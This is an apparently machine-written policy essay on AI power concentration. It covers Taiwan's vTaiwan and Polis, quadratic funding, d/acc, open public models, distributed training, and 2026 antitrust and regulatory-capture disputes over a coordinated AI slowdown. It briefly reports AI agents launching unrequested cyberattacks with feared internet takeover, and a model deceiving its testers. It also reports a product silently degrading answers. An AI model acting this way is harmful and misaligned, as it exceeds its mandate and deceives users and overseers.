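Autonomy can still concentrate power in another way, because a ruler with autonomous police needs fewer people to cooperate, even if the ruler can choose between many suppliers. The goal that Siddarth and colleagues criticise therefore threatens political power-sharing, though more because of how people could use the technology than because of who makes it.

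### vTaiwan and Polis

Their most detailed alternative comes from Taiwan. In 2014, students and activists occupied government buildings for more than three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China. Afterwards, the government asked the protesters to help it consult the public. Volunteer programmers in a group called g0v built vTaiwan, which combines online discussion with face-to-face meetings.

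Its first well-known case was Uber, whose arrival had angered taxi drivers. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of digital participation* (2022) describes four stages:

1. Volunteers defined the topic and invited Uber drivers, taxi companies, officials and others to take part.
2. More than 4,500 people voted on 145 short statements, using an online tool called Polis.
3. The main groups met in public for two hours to refine the results.
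4. Officials turned the proposals into a draft bill, and many of them passed.

Anyone using Polis can write a statement and vote on other people's, but nobody can reply. According to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), this gives trolls little reason to post. Polis puts people who vote alike into groups and draws a map of them. To find statements that every group supports, it multiplies together the share of each group that agrees, with a small correction for groups with few votes.

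In an invented example, 200 participants favour taxis and 100 favour Uber:

| Statement | Taxi group agrees | Uber group agrees | All who agree | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Uber | 90% | 5% | 62% | 0.045 |
| Let Uber operate without new rules | 5% | 90% | 33% | 0.045 |
| Every driver must have insurance | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0.72 |

A ban would win an ordinary vote, but Polis ranks it as low as having no new rules. Participants can see this and try to write statements that appeal to both groups. In the real debate, Uber's opponents outnumbered its supporters by about two to one, yet almost everyone agreed with seven statements, including that private passenger vehicles should be registered and that drivers should be free to join several fleets. However, the method favours questions on which people can agree. It helps a government less when it must choose between two sides, as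 it would if the only options were to ban Uber or allow it.

By August 2018, volunteers and officials had used vTaiwan in 26 cases, and by vTaiwan's own count 80 per cent led to decisive government action. But the government did not have to follow the results. In 2016, about 450 people agreed on rules for selling alcohol online after officials had been stuck for years. The government sent a bill to parliament, but a newly elected government withdrew it along with every other pending bill.

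Noveck's *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* reports that Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create vTaiwan, later said nobody had used it for a major decision since 2018. Other cities have had similar trouble. In Madrid, residents submitted 28,000 proposals through an online platform, and only one became policy. People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* says that volunteers now run vTaiwan without direct government support. They still test new methods. vTaiwan's *Where do we go as a society?* describes a consultation about AI in which they used AI to analyse the Polis results before holding meetings in person.

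Taiwan's government has its own platform, Join, where officials must give a reasoned answer to any petition with 5,000 supporters. Of the 13,853 proposals made by June 2022, 289 (about 2 per cent) reached that number. One successful petition led officials to allow wider sales of menstrual cups.

A newer experiment, in 2024, had a faster result. The government held an online assembly of 450 people chosen to reflect the population, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students*. They discussed false information, including advertisements that impersonate famous people to sell fake investments. Tang, a former protester who was digital minister at the time, says more than 85 per cent were happy with the final proposals and the rest could live with them. Parliament passed a law against such fraud that July.

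Tang also says that impersonation scams in advertisements fell by more than 94 per cent within a year of the law taking effect. The assembly and the law were not the only causes. DKI APCSS's *Competing in the Cognitive Domain* describes a wider anti-fraud campaign that began in the same year, which included AI tools to detect suspicious bank accounts and a website for reporting scam advertisements. The assembly probably helped the government act quickly with public support, but nobody has separated its effect from the campaign's.

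### Plurality and d/acc

Tang and the economist Glen Weyl, who co-wrote *How AI Fails Us*, built on Taiwan's experience in their book *Plurality* (2024). They want technology that helps people cooperate across social and cultural differences without making everyone alike. Examples include Polis and quadratic funding, a way to pay for things that benefit many people. Weyl developed quadratic funding with Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and the economist Zoë Hitzig.

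Under quadratic funding, a project that receives donations a, b, c and so on gets this total:

(√a + √b + √c + …)²

If ten people each give $1, the project gets 10² = $100, with a central fund paying the other $90. If one person gives $10, the project gets only $10, so the formula favors broad support over wealth. But a donor who can pretend to be ten people can also get the project the extra $90, so someone has to check identities.

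Buterin's programme is "d/acc", short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He proposed it in 2023 and revised it in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). He argues that people should speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, and choose ones that do not require giving a central authority more power. Buterin thinks defence, decentralisation and acceleration each depend on the others. If attack is easy, people will accept a strong ruler for protection. If only a central authority can defend them, they have no protection when it makes a mistake. A country that only slows down may lose to one that secretly continues.

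His main example is a future epidemic. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If air filters in buildings cut this to 1.5, the disease still spreads. If 60 per cent of people also wear a mask or stay at home when a pocket tester detects the virus, and this prevents 60 per cent of the infections they would have caused, each infected person infects an average of 1.5 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.96 others, and the outbreak shrinks. No government has to order anyone to stay at home, and the filters work before anyone has identified the virus.

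In January 2025, Buterin cited progress on openly published vaccine designs and on Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that adds corrections to posts when people who usually disagree find them helpful. He also admitted that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, were proprietary. He considers public funding methods essential to the programme because open projects often lack a way to earn money. But he says even quadratic funding has become a popularity contest that favours visible applications over the obscure software they depend on.

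### Public models and training at many sites

Governments can also pay for models directly. In July 2022, the research consortium BigScience released BLOOM, a large language model with 176 billion parameters that it had trained on a French public supercomputer. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes BLOOM as fully open.

Switzerland's Apertus followed in September 2025. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre built it and published the weights, the training data and the code. Because the data is public, researchers can check whether it contains a test question or trace a factual error in the model's output to the documents it came from. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages.

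Apertus gives public bodies a model they can inspect and keep, but not one that competes with the most advanced models. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. By that rule, the larger Apertus model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which came out two and a half years before Apertus. Kimi K3 has forty times as many parameters as the larger Apertus model.

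Training a model at many sites could let small owners pool their computers, but the machines have to keep exchanging updates to the model. Suppose several sites train a model with 10 billion parameters, and each exchange involves 20 gigabytes of data, which takes 160 seconds to send over an ordinary fast internet connection. If one training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange data after every step, the machines spend 94 per cent of their time waiting.

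In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind greatly reduced this problem with a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. With an exchange every 500 steps, the machines in the example would spend only 3 per cent of their time waiting. In late 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used this approach to train a model with 10 billion parameters on machines across three continents. By the same rule of thumb, the training took about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/350 of the number used for GPT-4.

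Training a model on machines in many places does not by itself spread control over it. A single company could use DiLoCo to train a model across its own data centres. If the machines belong to many owners, the owners still have to agree on what data to use, when to stop training and who may have the trained model.

### How pluralism could make AI safer

Pluralists want fewer points at which one mistake or bad decision affects everyone. Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the data company Databricks, gives an example in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026). Anthropic adopted a policy that let its product silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be training competing models, then reversed it after researchers complained. Customers who depended on that product could not have known their answers were worse, while a laboratory with its own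 model would have been unaffected.

Different kinds of technology may also fail in different ways, whereas models from rival companies often fail in the same ways. For example, a laboratory test can catch a language model's mistake even when a second language model would repeat it.

People can supply information that a central system lacks. After Typhoon Danas damaged asbestos roofs in Tainan in 2025, volunteers and officials combined aerial surveys with inspections on the ground to update a map of the danger, according to Taiwan Insight's *Grassroots Citizens in Taiwan Use Digital Tools to Build Whole-of-Society Solidarity* (2026). A resident may recognise a broken asbestos tile that a camera has missed. This kind of participation helps less with risks that residents cannot detect, such as an AI company's new model planning to deceive its testers.

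Stronger defences would help no matter who builds the AI. An air filter protects people from a natural virus, a terrorist's virus and one designed by a rogue AI. Secure software protects a power station from both criminals and AI systems. The argument for better defences is the strongest part of the safety case because it does not depend on trusting a particular developer or on having many developers.

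### General models and the race

Since Siddarth and colleagues wrote that the dominant approach consistently failed to deliver prosperity, general models have become able to do many jobs that used to need separate systems, such as translating, programming and analysing images. They can also apply what they learn in one field to another. A hundred specialised models at $50 million each would cost as much as one general model at $5 billion, and each specialised model would need its own data and engineers.

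This counts heavily against pluralism as a plan to replace large models with small ones. It counts less against Polis, which does something a larger model cannot do alone. A model might predict what Taiwanese voters think about Uber, but a prediction does not give them a say or commit them to a compromise. A general model can also be part of a pluralist project, as it was when vTaiwan used AI to analyse opinions.

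A country that turns away from frontier AI might lose influence to one that keeps developing it. Siddarth and colleagues reply that the race between China and the West is a false choice, because both sides are moving towards control by a technical elite. That is a good reason to care about what kind of AI a democracy builds, but caring about this does not protect the democracy from a rival with much stronger AI. Buterin's remark about countries that secretly carry on supports the objection.

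Developing many kinds of technology does not have to mean giving up on larger models, however. One per cent of what four American technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026 is $7.45 billion, enough to pay for many projects like Apertus or vTaiwan.

Konwinski wants to spend such money on a research commons, where universities, companies and governments would share computing power and work on advanced models in the open. He cites the internet as a precedent. Telephone and computer companies had strong reasons to build closed networks, but Vint Cerf helped develop rules that let any network connect to any other, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could add to it. Industries grew on infrastructure that no single company owned.

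The comparison with the internet supports public investment better than it supports a prediction that AI will stay open. The internet's protocols cost little to copy and became more useful as more people adopted them, whereas a frontier model costs billions and soon needs replacing. Open protocols also did not stop a few companies from dominating search and online shopping. Konwinski accepts that a commons could not match the budgets of the largest laboratories. He hopes that having less money would push its researchers towards cheaper designs and safety methods that the laboratories have overlooked, which is possible but not yet shown.

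### Open release and dangerous abilities

Many pluralist projects publish what they make, which can spread dangerous abilities as well as useful ones. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, and that users can train away its safeguards. If such a model turns out to help people design biological weapons, its publisher can advise users to stop using it but cannot make them stop.

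Supporters of openness reply that secrecy is also dangerous. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that if rules restrict powerful models, only people rich enough to train them or ruthless enough to steal them will have them, leaving everyone else weaker. This is a reasonable worry about political power, but it does not show that having the same model as an attacker would let people defend themselves against a new virus.

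How well defences work depends partly on how soon they are ready. If infections double every three days and a vaccine takes three weeks to design and make, there will be 128 times as many cases by the time it is ready. Air filters that people had already installed would work from the first day. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* suggests that fast progress in AI could favour attackers, because a small advantage in intelligence may give a very large advantage in offence. Defences therefore need to be in place before the abilities they guard against, so even someone who wants most models to be open has a reason to delay publishing some of them.

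In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan and colleagues look for a middle course that combines better technical safeguards, common standards and more preparation across society.

Companies also have commercial reasons to support open models. Idah's *Open-Weight Déjà Vu* reports that in July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a public letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights too early. Open models can weaken the leading developers while strengthening Nvidia, whose chips they run on.

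### Why dispersed power still needs rules

In Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Alex Chalmers criticises activists who want communities to own AI and develop small models for particular tasks. Chalmers traces this idea through Lewis Mumford to nineteenth-century anarchists. It is often unclear who belongs to the community, and the people who attend its meetings are usually activists and professionals. Someone also has to pay for the computers, set common standards and settle disputes between communities. Communities cannot do all this by voluntary agreement, because they lack the money, skills and legal authority.

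Chalmers prefers the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people share fisheries, forests and water. The arrangements that lasted put users in charge, relied on knowledge they gained from daily use, and had several ways of catching cheats. Larger bodies dealt with problems that local ones could not solve. In eastern Spain, associations of farmers share out the water in each canal, and a tribunal in Valencia has settled disputes between them for at least five centuries.

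For AI, this would mean letting institutions with relevant experience set rules for its use. Cancer doctors would judge tools for cancer care. Insurers could charge more to clinics that ignored the doctors' advice, and hospitals could refuse to buy tools that failed the doctors' standards. Governments would still handle dangers such as the theft of a frontier model's weights. Belshaw calls this approach "bounded decentralisation" in *The concentration of power in AI labs*.

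Such institutions would make developers answer to several bodies, but Chalmers concedes that they cannot undo the concentration among developers. If all hospitals rejected one model, they might have only two others to choose from. Professional bodies can also put their own interests first. One reader of the essay imagined taxi drivers declaring self-driving cars unsafe to protect their jobs. In the Uber case, vTaiwan reduced this danger by including Uber's drivers and the public as well as taxi companies.

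Buterin also relies on central rules when the danger is great enough. He would first make people legally liable for harm their AI causes, and perhaps extend this to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, to give them a reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would have large AI computers stop working unless three international bodies all approved their use every week. He wants to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. Any one of the three bodies could halt nearly all large-scale AI by refusing to sign, which conflicts with his programme's aim of dispersing power. Buterin accepts that this would only buy time, since in five years a laptop may be able to do what needs a supercomputer today.

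### Whether societies can steer innovation

All these proposals assume that people can choose which technologies to develop. Acemoglu and another economist, Simon Johnson, defend this assumption in the book *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that inventors can design technology either to replace workers or to give them new tasks, and that powerful people have too often chosen replacement. They want governments, unions and voters to push innovation the other way, for example by subsidising technologies that raise labour's share of income.

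The economist Noah Smith was not convinced. In Noahpinion's *Book review*, he writes that he could not find one case in the book where a union or government had made a company choose a different technology for the benefit of workers. He also doubts that anyone can predict which inventions will help. Experts expected AI to replace radiologists within a few years, but demand for radiologists grew. Acemoglu's research found that industrial robots reduced employment, but Smith lists six later studies in which automation was mostly associated with more jobs. However, several of those studies looked at individual companies, and a company that buys robots may grow by taking customers, and therefore jobs, from competitors that don't.

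Labour's share is also an awkward test. Suppose a factory adds $10 million of value a year and pays $6 million of it in wages. A new machine raises the value to $12 million and wages to $6.6 million. The workers earn 10 per cent more, but their share falls from 60 to 55 per cent, so by this test the machine would count as harmful.

*How AI Fails Us* recounts a history that partly answers Smith. In the 1960s, a US military research agency funded work on computers that would help people think and communicate, because its official J. C. R. Licklider believed in that goal. The agency's network grew into the internet. Douglas Engelbart, a researcher who shared the goal, demonstrated windows and the mouse in 1968. Governments can therefore steer research towards a purpose. But the officials who funded the network did not know how it would affect wages, so the case does not show that governments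 can steer research towards a particular income distribution.

Smith would let inventors build what they like and have the government help workers directly, for instance with a wage subsidy funded by taxes on capital income. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year and a machine that could do the same job costs $45,000. With a 15 per cent subsidy, the worker costs the employer $42,500 and keeps the job. The government does not have to predict anything about the machine, and inventors have more reason to make tools that workers can use.

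The subsidy would do less to protect workers' political power. If the machine's cost fell to $20,000, keeping the worker employed would take a subsidy of more than 60 per cent, and most of the worker's pay would depend on the government continuing it. A worker in that position could not put much pressure on the employer or the government by going on strike.

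## When safety measures reduce the number of competitors

Governments can also steer AI by slowing it down. For that to happen, either rival developers have to agree to hold back together, or a government has to decide who may train and release powerful models. Both methods could make AI safer, but they could also protect the leading companies. Rivals that coordinate on safety may stop competing in other ways, and a rule that costs a large developer very little may keep a small one out of the market.

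### The call for a slowdown

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who thought developers had to coordinate to survive. The article also described obstacles, including a stock market that depended heavily on AI.

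Anthropic's chief executive made a similar appeal on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

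1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second is legally difficult because competitors would be restraining themselves jointly. Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all responded favourably. Altman added that the companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to start work.

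President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that subscribers therefore get less for their money. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements in restraint of trade. The plaintiffs want a court order against the alleged agreement and damages of three times the proven loss.

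In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) writes that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew about the legal risk. The complaint contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask Congress for a law.

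Public support for an idea is weak evidence of an agreement, since four executives can reach the same view separately. The plaintiffs have better evidence from OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The strength of that evidence depends on what the companies discussed, because comparing safety tests is very different from comparing release dates. Google also released Gemini 4 Carbon in October and Gemini 4 Neon in November, so any agreement had no obvious effect on its releases. The plaintiffs could reply that the models would have been better without an agreement, which would be hard to prove or disprove.

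Even a weak antitrust case can discourage cooperation. Suppose a jury decided that slower progress had cost 50 million subscribers $2 a month for six months. Their loss would be $600 million, and the companies would owe $1.8 billion because US antitrust law triples damages.

### What competitors may agree on

Antitrust law treats different kinds of safety cooperation differently. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses joint testing, shared information and pooled resources, none of which requires anyone to hold back a product.

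| What competitors do | Example | Effect on competition | Legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share safety findings | One developer warns others about a trick that defeats models' safeguards | Little, if they don't discuss prices or release plans | Low |
| Agree on common standards | All developers use the same test for help with biological weapons | Customers can compare models, but the test may be too expensive for small developers | Depends on the standard |
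| Agree to delay products | Nobody releases a stronger model for six months | Customers wait longer for better models | High |

Courts usually judge agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as price fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the reason for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a coordinated pause could fall into this category, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

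A court might still choose the rule of reason. In 1984, the Supreme Court applied it to limits on televised college football, because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some things. AI developers would have trouble making this argument, since each can release a model without the others' cooperation.

The rule of reason might not protect a pause either, because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that the cheapest bidder might cut corners, and that a badly designed bridge or building could kill people. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for customers, so competitors could not defend limiting it by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

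Developers who agreed to delay their models because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument as the engineers. A common safety test would be easier to defend, because it would add to competition by letting customers compare models and choose the safer one. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about a pause if the danger were catastrophic and fell mostly on people who were not customers. But a company's lawyers would have to advise it before any court had ruled on the question.

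Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If one model fails, its developer stops work on it and the others pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. Felstead explains that the legal risk grows with the firmness of the commitment, from little if each developer decides for itself to a great deal if they sign a pact. Each developer could instead hire the same auditor, which would be easier to defend legally, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

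The features that would make a pause work also make it legally dangerous. Developers will stop only if they trust the others to stop, so they need clear commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating. A plaintiff could use all of these to prove that an agreement exists.

A company can avoid the legal problem by slowing down alone, but this may not achieve much. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by only two or three days.

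### Exemption, guidance or neither

Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that hurt competitors. Another thought an ordinary standard-setting organisation might be enough.

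One expert rejected the idea that officials should weigh lost competition against safety, partly because of the *Professional Engineers* case. If safety could excuse a restraint on competition, other social goals might too. This expert preferred guidance to an exemption because an agency can change or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can change a law. At least one respondent was open to an exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby group, published the answers without names or a count, so they are more useful for their reasoning than as a survey of the profession.

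Several experts suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to sue over a plan the company has described. Such a letter would help developers who want to run a joint test, but it would not stop private plaintiffs or states from suing. The subscribers could have sued even if Anthropic had received one. Only an exemption passed by Congress could reliably protect the companies from such lawsuits.

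Congress has already passed an exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. In March 2026, Felstead argued in Lawfare that this exemption could be a model for AI safety. In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed a narrow exemption for developers that share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). Such an exemption would protect a developer that warned its competitors about a dangerous flaw, but not developers that agreed to delay releases.

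The agencies could also make the existing rules clearer. According to a Mercatus Center submission, they withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on cooperation between competitors and asked in February 2026 whether to write new ones. The antitrust lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says developers already have more room to work together on safety than the argument about a waiver suggests.

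In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". They would instead structure the safety talks until the country has better political leadership. This can be done without an exemption, for instance by limiting the agenda to safety findings, having an independent lawyer present and publishing a record afterwards. These measures would make collusion harder, but they would not make an agreement to delay lawful.

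A law that required all frontier developers to stop at a certain danger level would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. American antitrust law also generally protects companies that lobby together, even for a law that would hurt their competitors. Developers who want a slowdown therefore have a strong legal reason to ask the government to impose one.

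### The charge of regulatory capture

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause because he thought authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

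David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which a company or industry gets a regulator to serve its interests instead of the public's, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The plan had little support outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026).

Other critics made similar objections to the September proposal. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reported a concern that a slowdown would strengthen the largest developers just as many others were trying to catch up. Mills, describing critics who suspect the leaders of trying to entrench themselves, names Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry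 regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on who has to slow down. Suppose the leading model scores 100 points and gains 10 every quarter, while a newcomer's model scores 80 and gains 15. The newcomer catches up after four quarters. If a rule limits developers that have reached 100 points to gaining 5 points a quarter, the newcomer catches up after two. If the rule limits everyone to 5 points, the newcomer stays 20 points behind for as long as the rule lasts.

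By this reasoning, Amodei's waiting period would help rivals if it applied only at the frontier. It could also stop a leader from using its best model to build a better one and pulling further ahead. But the rule would protect the leaders if they could keep selling their models while newcomers had to get expensive approval to reach the frontier.

Anthropic also took on some burdens itself, which counts somewhat against the charge that it only wanted to hinder its rivals. But a sincere safety proposal can still keep competitors out.

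Sacks had earlier said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state office where Americans queue for driving licences. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. But an industry can thrive with very few companies. Passenger flights are very safe and widely available, yet Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large airliners. This example does not prove that regulation caused the concentration, because designing an airliner costs so much that most newcomers would stay out even without safety certification.

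### The US government as gatekeeper

The US government already has some control over when models come out. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Amodei thought the order did not go far enough and wanted compulsory tests for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

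On 12 June, two days after that article appeared, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these actions amount to licensing in practice. A developer that knows the government can force it to withdraw a model will probably cooperate with a test even if the test is officially voluntary.

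The arrangement can improve safety if officials find a serious danger before the public gets the model. It also gives the government influence over companies that want permission to release their products. As of early November, the administration was refusing to publish information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without published rules, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat companies that criticise the president the same as those that support him.

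Large developers can deal with such a system more easily because they employ lobbyists and security experts, and can often find out informally what officials want. A new developer cannot prepare for a test whose rules are secret. But the largest companies can also lose, as Anthropic did. A business that needed one of Anthropic's withdrawn models had 19 days to try a competitor's, and may not have gone back.

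Foreign developers may gain as well. If every American release were delayed by 30 days and Chinese developers kept their current pace, the lag between American and Chinese models available to customers, now about three months, would shrink by a third. The gain would be smaller if Chinese developers learn from American models, because they would get access to those models later too.

Published rules and equal deadlines would reduce the opportunities for favouritism. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a design in which a government centre must evaluate each frontier model before release but cannot block its release. If the centre misses its deadline, the developer may release the model. The deadline protects developers from delays by officials, but the evaluation offers little safety if the centre has too few staff to finish on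 time.

### How different rules affect newcomers

Safety rules often impose a fixed cost, which is the same for a large developer and a small one. Suppose a law requires each developer to spend $10 million a year on risk reports, security and outside tests:

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $25 billion | $50 million |
| Cost of compliance | $10 million | $10 million |
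| Share of revenue | 0.04% | 20% |

The large developer could recover the cost by raising its prices by less than 0.1 per cent. The small one would have to raise its prices by about 20 per cent, and would probably lose customers to the large one. So the law could increase concentration even though it treats both companies the same.

Lawmakers can exempt small companies. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for fewer hurdles for small companies that are not at the frontier. But if an exemption ends at $100 million of revenue, a company that grows from $99 million to $101 million gains $2 million in sales and a $10 million compliance bill. It might stop growing, or sell itself to a large developer that already pays for compliance. Phasing in the cost avoids this jump. For example, a company could contribute 10 per cent of its revenue above $100 million to a fund for safety tests,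 up to $10 million. At $101 million of revenue, it would pay $100,000.

Revenue is also a poor measure of danger, because a well-funded start-up may train a very capable model before it sells anything. Some proposals therefore use the computation used in training instead. In October 2026, Sacks criticised a draft bill that would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. He said Anthropic had written the bill. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the limit would eventually apply to much smaller start-ups.

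Sacks has a point about the fixed limit of 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 took about twice that much computation and cost roughly $100 million to train, so training a model at the limit would have cost about $50 million in 2023. If the price of computation halved every two years, the same training would cost about $6 million in 2029. The limit can also miss capable models such as DeepSeek-V3, which surpassed GPT-4 using only a third as many operations as the limit.

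A regulator could raise the limit each year, or use it only to decide which models need a cheap first test. Models would then face the expensive rules only if they showed dangerous abilities in that test. This would spare most start-ups, but someone would have to design a test that developers could not easily cheat.

Another option is a liability law, which would make developers pay for the harm they cause without telling them which precautions to take. A new company would have no reports to file, so it could enter the market cheaply. But liability deters a small company less, because it cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose two developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of damage, and a $2 million precaution would remove the risk. The precaution would save a developer that could pay for all the damage an average of $10 million in damages, but it would save a developer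 with only $50 million an average of $500,000. The smaller developer would therefore have no financial reason to take it.

Compulsory insurance would make insurers pay for the harm developers cause, and insurers would charge careless developers more. The requirement would also make entry harder for new companies, because insurers have little experience of AI disasters and may refuse to cover a new company or charge it a very high premium.

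Outside testing can help a newcomer that customers don't yet trust, because a good result from an independent laboratory is stronger evidence than the company's own promises. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that governments require such tests for the most capable models. But if only a few private organisations are qualified to run required tests, the largest developers may book most of their time, and a newcomer that can't find a tester would be unable to release its model. Testers that rely on a few large developers for business may also hesitate to fail their models.

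The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing could be quicker and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers. If a levy of 0.04 per cent of revenue paid for the tests, the large developer in the example would still pay $10 million a year, but the small one would pay only $20,000. A government laboratory would give officials more power over the companies, so developers would need a way to appeal to someone outside the department that runs it.
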